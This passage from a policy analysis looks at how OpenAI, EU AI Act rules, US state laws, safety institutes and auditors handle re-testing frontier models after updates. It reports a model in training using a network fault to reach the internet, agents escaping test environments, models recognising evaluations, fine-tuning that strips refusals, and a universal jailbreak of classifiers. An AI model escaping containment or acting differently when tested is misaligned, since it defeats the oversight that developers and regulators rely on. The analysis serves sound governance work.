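Many of the policies in the table were designed mainly around release, but the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 happened while OpenAI was still testing the models involved. In response, OpenAI moved some of its checks earlier. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. OpenAI also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it trained and tested at a smaller scale.

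The same post extends monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. If the monitors find what looks like a serious violation and staff can't rule it out within 30 minutes, staff are expected to pause the work. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers. That is a substantial increase, but monitoring can catch bad behaviour between formal tests, including behaviour that no test was designed to find.

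By the time OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, it had also introduced an alignment evaluation that a model must pass before employees can use it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) doesn't give the pass mark, so outsiders can't tell how demanding the evaluation is. To test for jailbreaks, OpenAI combined regression tests based on attacks from earlier rounds with new attacks from its latest automated attackers. This is a good combination because the old attacks show whether earlier protections have weakened, and the new ones show whether those protections are still enough.

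Despite the new checks, on 20 September a model in training used a fault in OpenAI's network settings to get limited access to the internet. The Chinese news report *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (IT之家) states that OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. A stop like this also delays the safety tests that would show whether a model is fit to continue.

Nine days after the incident, OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* reports that the guidelines call on developers to track how often a model recognises that it is being tested and to set levels that block further progress. The guidelines don't cover internal or external deployment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) partly fills that gap by requiring a safety review before a model moves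 from research to employee use, and another before public release.

These reviews can stop a model that is no more capable than its predecessor but behaves worse, which a rule based only on capability would miss. OpenAI says it held back GPT-6.1 Astra, for example, because the model needed more time to meet its safety standards. OpenAI is also rewriting the Preparedness Framework, much of which dates from 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The new version could usefully specify which alignment tests OpenAI must repeat when it makes a small update to a model already in use.

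## What laws and public testing bodies require after a change

Developers can rewrite their own rules on re-testing, as Anthropic and Google DeepMind have done, but they can't rewrite the European Union's AI Act. The Act covers providers, meaning companies that put a general-purpose AI model on the EU market under their own name. Most providers must keep technical documentation up to date. Providers of models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, must also evaluate them, reduce their risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are basic arithmetic steps.

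The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as a single model, before and after release. The Commission chose this broad definition because compression, merging and further training make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins. A provider therefore can't escape its duties by renaming an update or keeping the old name. It has to assess the model's risks continuously, with more thorough assessments at regular intervals and before key decisions.

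The same definition may also postpone some duties. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025, and that deadline covers those models throughout their lifecycle. A version released in late 2026 might therefore get the later deadline if it comes from the same pre-training run as a model sold in July 2025. Outsiders can rarely check this because developers seldom disclose which versions share a run.

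### When a provider must update its report

Most of the relevant providers have signed a voluntary code of practice that sets out one way to comply with the Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the code for models with systemic risk, requires providers to send a Model Report for each new model to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises them. In the report, the provider explains why the model's risks are acceptable and lists the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold.

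A provider must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe something has materially undermined this explanation. The code's examples cover most of what happened to Heron, the invented model. Further training, new tools and more computing power at run time count if they materially change what the model can do or tends to do. The discovery that Heron's grader rejected correct answers could also count, as a sign that the assessment was materially inaccurate, and so could a serious incident involving a similar model.

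| Situation | What the provider owes, and when |
|---|---|
| It deliberately changes the model in a way that requires an update | A full risk assessment and an updated report, both finished before it releases the change |
| It learns of other grounds, such as an incident or a faulty test | An updated report within a "reasonable" time |
| Nothing has happened, but the model is among its most capable on the market | An updated report at least every six months, with three exceptions |
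| It has confirmed an updated report | Access for the AI Office within five business days |

The AI Office may accept an interim report and wait up to 15 business days for the full one if it believes the provider is acting in good faith.

The deadline for deliberate changes is stricter than anything in the developers' policies described above, but it applies only if the provider decides that a change is material. The sycophantic GPT-4o update, for example, might not have seemed material until users complained. The code partly makes up for this by requiring lighter tests throughout a model's life and monitoring after release. Providers choose what triggers the lighter tests, such as a period of time, an amount of training or a new group of users.

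A full assessment also doesn't require running every test again, because a provider may keep any parts of the earlier work that are still appropriate. The code therefore still allows carry-over claims like those in OpenAI's cards. But the AI Office normally sees the full, unredacted report, including a comparison of scores across versions, and can question the provider about it.

The six-month rule is a backstop for changes that nobody judged important. It has three exceptions, which OpenAI's framework repeats: the model is unchanged, a more capable model is due within a month, or the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than another. The code's first exception is slightly stricter than OpenAI's because it requires no change at all, while OpenAI's allows immaterial changes. The exceptions address the main objection to a fixed interval, that safety staff would spend their time documenting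 models that haven't changed.

### Relying on an earlier model's assessment

The code sets out when a provider can rely on the assessment of an earlier "safe reference model". For each kind of risk, the provider must show that:

- it foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause harm
- the new model scores no higher than the reference model on light benchmarks of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk, apart from minor gains that don't materially increase it
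- it knows of no difference in abilities, tendencies or safeguards that would materially increase the risk.

A model that meets these conditions doesn't need outside evaluation for that risk. The exemption is more useful for smaller models and modest updates than for successors, which usually score higher. For example, based on the published biology scores, the July version of GPT-5.6 Sol could plausibly have served as the reference for the August version.

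The required benchmarks measure only ability. The third condition covers behaviour, but only *known* differences, and a provider that hasn't run alignment tests on the new version may not know of any. The code requires providers to leave a safety margin wide enough to account for missing information, but doesn't specify how wide.

The reference model may also not have gone through the code's assessment. A model that was on the market before the code was published in July 2025 can serve as a reference without it, as long as the provider knows the model well and has no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. If a reference model later stops qualifying, the provider has six months to find another or to do the work it skipped. A mistake in one old assessment could therefore affect several newer models for six months after its discovery.

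### When a customer's changes make it the provider

These rules apply to changes by the original provider. Another company that modifies a model takes on a provider's duties only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission's rough test of significance is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

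Providers can estimate the training compute of some large language models with the formula

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Suppose a developer trained a 400-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens. Training took about 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the threshold for a modification is a third of that, 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A company that trains all the weights further would need more than 5 trillion tokens to exceed it.

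By contrast, Betley's team made GPT-4o misaligned by fine-tuning it on 6,000 examples of insecure code. If each example were 500 tokens long, one pass through them would process 3 million tokens and use 7.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP on the invented model. The threshold is about 1.7 million times higher. Qi and colleagues removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals with ten harmful examples, which would take even less compute.

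If the modifier doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it, the threshold for a model with systemic risk becomes a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. The invented model would reach this threshold with further training on 1.4 trillion tokens, so the rule is 3.6 times stricter for a company that lacks this information. If three companies in turn each add 30% of the original compute, none of them becomes the provider, although the final model has had 90% more training compute than the original.

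The Commission defends the threshold partly by arguing that a provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the model's systemic risk. This seems to imply that providers can foresee the effects of smaller modifications, but the fine-tuning experiments described earlier make that doubtful.

A rule based on compute is at least easy to apply, and it spares thousands of small companies from rules designed for frontier developers. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, most fine-tuning will fall below the threshold. The guidelines aren't legally binding and describe the one-third figure as only indicative, so the Commission could argue that a small but dangerous fine-tune is a significant change, though the FAQ gives little sign that the Commission intends to.

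Under the code, the original provider keeps part of the responsibility for small changes. It has to check that its safeguards hold up against attacks that include fine-tuning, and its tests must draw as much capability out of the model as likely attackers could. OpenAI's worst-case training of gpt-oss is this kind of test. The original provider may also be responsible for changes that customers make through its fine-tuning service. The Commission decides case by case who modified a model, and control of the weights is an important factor. The original developer of a closed model usually keeps that control.

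### How the Commission has used its powers

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself, require safeguards and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission describes technical discussions with providers as the first choice, with formal powers available if discussions aren't enough.

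The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set covered security, testing by outside experts and monitoring after release. The other, sent to more than 30 companies, covered copyright and training data.

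On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about agents that had escaped their test environments. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). The Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and which incidents had happened in Europe. She said requests for information were the usual first step and investigations could follow.

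It isn't settled whether the Act covers a model that its developer is still testing. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official as saying the rules won't apply during testing unless the model gets out and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Some lawyers think the Act covers only models already on the market. If the official's reading holds, the Act can be enforced against an unreleased version only after it has caused harm outside the company, when testing can no longer prevent that harm.

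The AI Office also has few people to check whether providers' updates are adequate. Its evaluation unit has 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter had called for 100 staff in the office's AI safety unit. They assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties, but warned that hundreds of models might pass the compute threshold within a few years.

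### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. The law doesn't define a substantial modification, but it requires a developer with annual revenue above $500 million to explain in its published safety framework how it decides when a model has changed enough to need a new report.

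This lets each company set its own standard but makes that standard visible, so outsiders can check whether the company applies it consistently. Large developers must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk in the report, but the law doesn't prescribe new tests for each version. OpenAI would now break the law by documenting an update as late as it did for GPT-5 in October 2025, but only if the update was a substantial modification. SB 53 mostly doesn't cover small changes by customers, because it applies to developers that used the required amount of computing themselves.

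New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Lawmakers amended it to follow California's framework closely, so it will probably be similarly unclear about which updates matter. Illinois' SB 315 adds annual audits from 2028. A company can't avoid these audits by calling its updates minor, but a model updated every month would have 11 more versions before the next audit.

| Rule | What counts as a change | Who decides at first |
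|---|---|---|
| EU code, provider's own changes | Anything that materially undermines the case that risks are acceptable | The provider, with the AI Office able to question it |
| EU guidelines, other companies' changes | As a rough guide, training with more than a third of the original compute | The company making the change |
| California, SB 53 | A "substantially modified version" | The developer, under criteria that large developers must publish |
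| New York, RAISE Act | Similar to California | The developer |
| Illinois, SB 315 | For audits, the passing of a year | The calendar |

### What public institutes test

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK's AISI test frontier models, mostly by agreement with developers. The experts behind the EU code's safety chapter pointed out that AISI has no regulation to enforce. Developers therefore largely determine which unreleased version the two bodies receive and how long they have it.

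The institutes sometimes test again after an update. AISI retested Claude Mythos Preview when a newer checkpoint arrived, and it tested GPT-6.2 Astra within months of testing GPT-6 Astra. CAISI's 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek covered three successive releases, R1, R1-0528 and V3.1, which it could test without the company's help because DeepSeek publishes its weights. For closed models, retesting depends on the developer offering the new version and the institute having the staff to examine it.

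Safeguards suit repeated testing better because developers can change them quickly. Anthropic said in September 2025 that both institutes had tested several versions of the classifiers protecting its models. The institutes found weaknesses, including a universal jailbreak (one that works across many harmful requests), and Anthropic restructured the safeguard in response. Repeated access let the testers see whether a fix worked and whether it created a new weakness.

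Claude Fable 5 is a more public case of re-testing after a safeguard changed. The model was suspended in June 2026 and returned in July after a new test of the changed safeguard. If a developer changes only a safeguard that is separate from the model, the old results for the model's ability remain valid, so the re-test can focus on protection. Testers should combine old and new attacks, as OpenAI does for jailbreaks, and check that the safeguard doesn't block too many legitimate requests. When a model's risks are no longer acceptable, the EU code likewise calls for the provider to restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add protections and assess the risks again before going ahead.

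The code also gives researchers outside government a way to retest a model after its release. Providers must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Providers normally can't delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. They don't have to grant this access for a risk if the model counts as at least similarly safe to a reference model on that risk.

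### Audits whose findings can lapse

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn that an auditor's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks of the audit. They propose that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding, and that the finding lapse automatically when an important assumption no longer holds. Auditors would examine slow-changing things, such as a company's safety culture, at regular intervals. A new release or a serious incident would prompt a separate review, and software would continuously check for changes in configuration or in how the model answers.

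An auditor might find that Heron solves fewer than 30 of the 50 hacking tasks, and state that this finding holds only for the February checkpoint, only with the tools used in the test, and only until somebody finds a serious fault in the grading. The finding would then have expired as soon as the tools changed in March. Without these conditions, people would have kept citing it until the next audit.

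If every change to a model invalidated its audit findings, a company might put off fixing a security flaw to avoid paying for another audit. Invalidating only the findings that a change could plausibly affect would reduce this problem, but someone would have to judge which those are. Chauvin and colleagues' cheap hourly checks could help detect undeclared changes.

Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which matches the best current practice, auditors examine one system for a limited time and rely heavily on what the company provides. At the highest, they check continuously and can rule out material deception by the company. The two highest levels aren't yet technically or organisationally feasible. Costs rise with each level, and automation can reduce only some of them. Several contributors work for organisations that assess AI systems, such as METR and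 Apollo Research, and would probably gain work from the proposal. Their interest justifies examining the cost estimates closely when they appear, but it doesn't weaken the argument that findings go out of date.

Companies also have reasons to limit what auditors can see. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that deeper access could expose trade secrets or ways around safeguards, take up staff time and interfere with release schedules. They think companies can manage most of these problems by borrowing methods from other industries, such as temporary accounts, on-site rooms for reading documents and interfaces that let testers analyse a model's internal activity without copying its weights.

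Charnock and colleagues suggest that after a minor update, testers may only need to send prompts and read the answers. That would keep costs down and make frequent re-testing more realistic. But Che and colleagues found that prompts alone can miss a lot. Someone also has to establish that the update is minor, and the developer's description isn't strong evidence. Auditors could test most updates with prompts alone and pick a few at random for deeper examination, which would give companies a reason to describe every update accurately.

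### Changes approved in advance

A US law passed in December 2022 lets medical device manufacturers ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a plan for future software changes along with the device. The plan describes the changes, explains how the manufacturer will test each one and what results it must achieve, and assesses the risks. Once the plan is approved, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan. Other significant changes still need the FDA's review.

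For example, the plan for a program that finds tumours in scans might allow retraining on images from new scanners if the program still finds at least 92% of tumours in a fixed test. If a retrained version finds only 90%, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan.

This works because a medical device has a defined purpose, so the regulator can choose the relevant tests in advance. A frontier model has no single purpose, and further training may produce an ability or tendency that nobody planned to test for. Advance approval would therefore suit narrow changes better than new rounds of training. For instance, a regulator could let Heron's developer release compressed copies if the copies refused harmful requests nearly as often as the original on a private set of prompts. The plan would have to add new prompts periodically to keep up with attackers.
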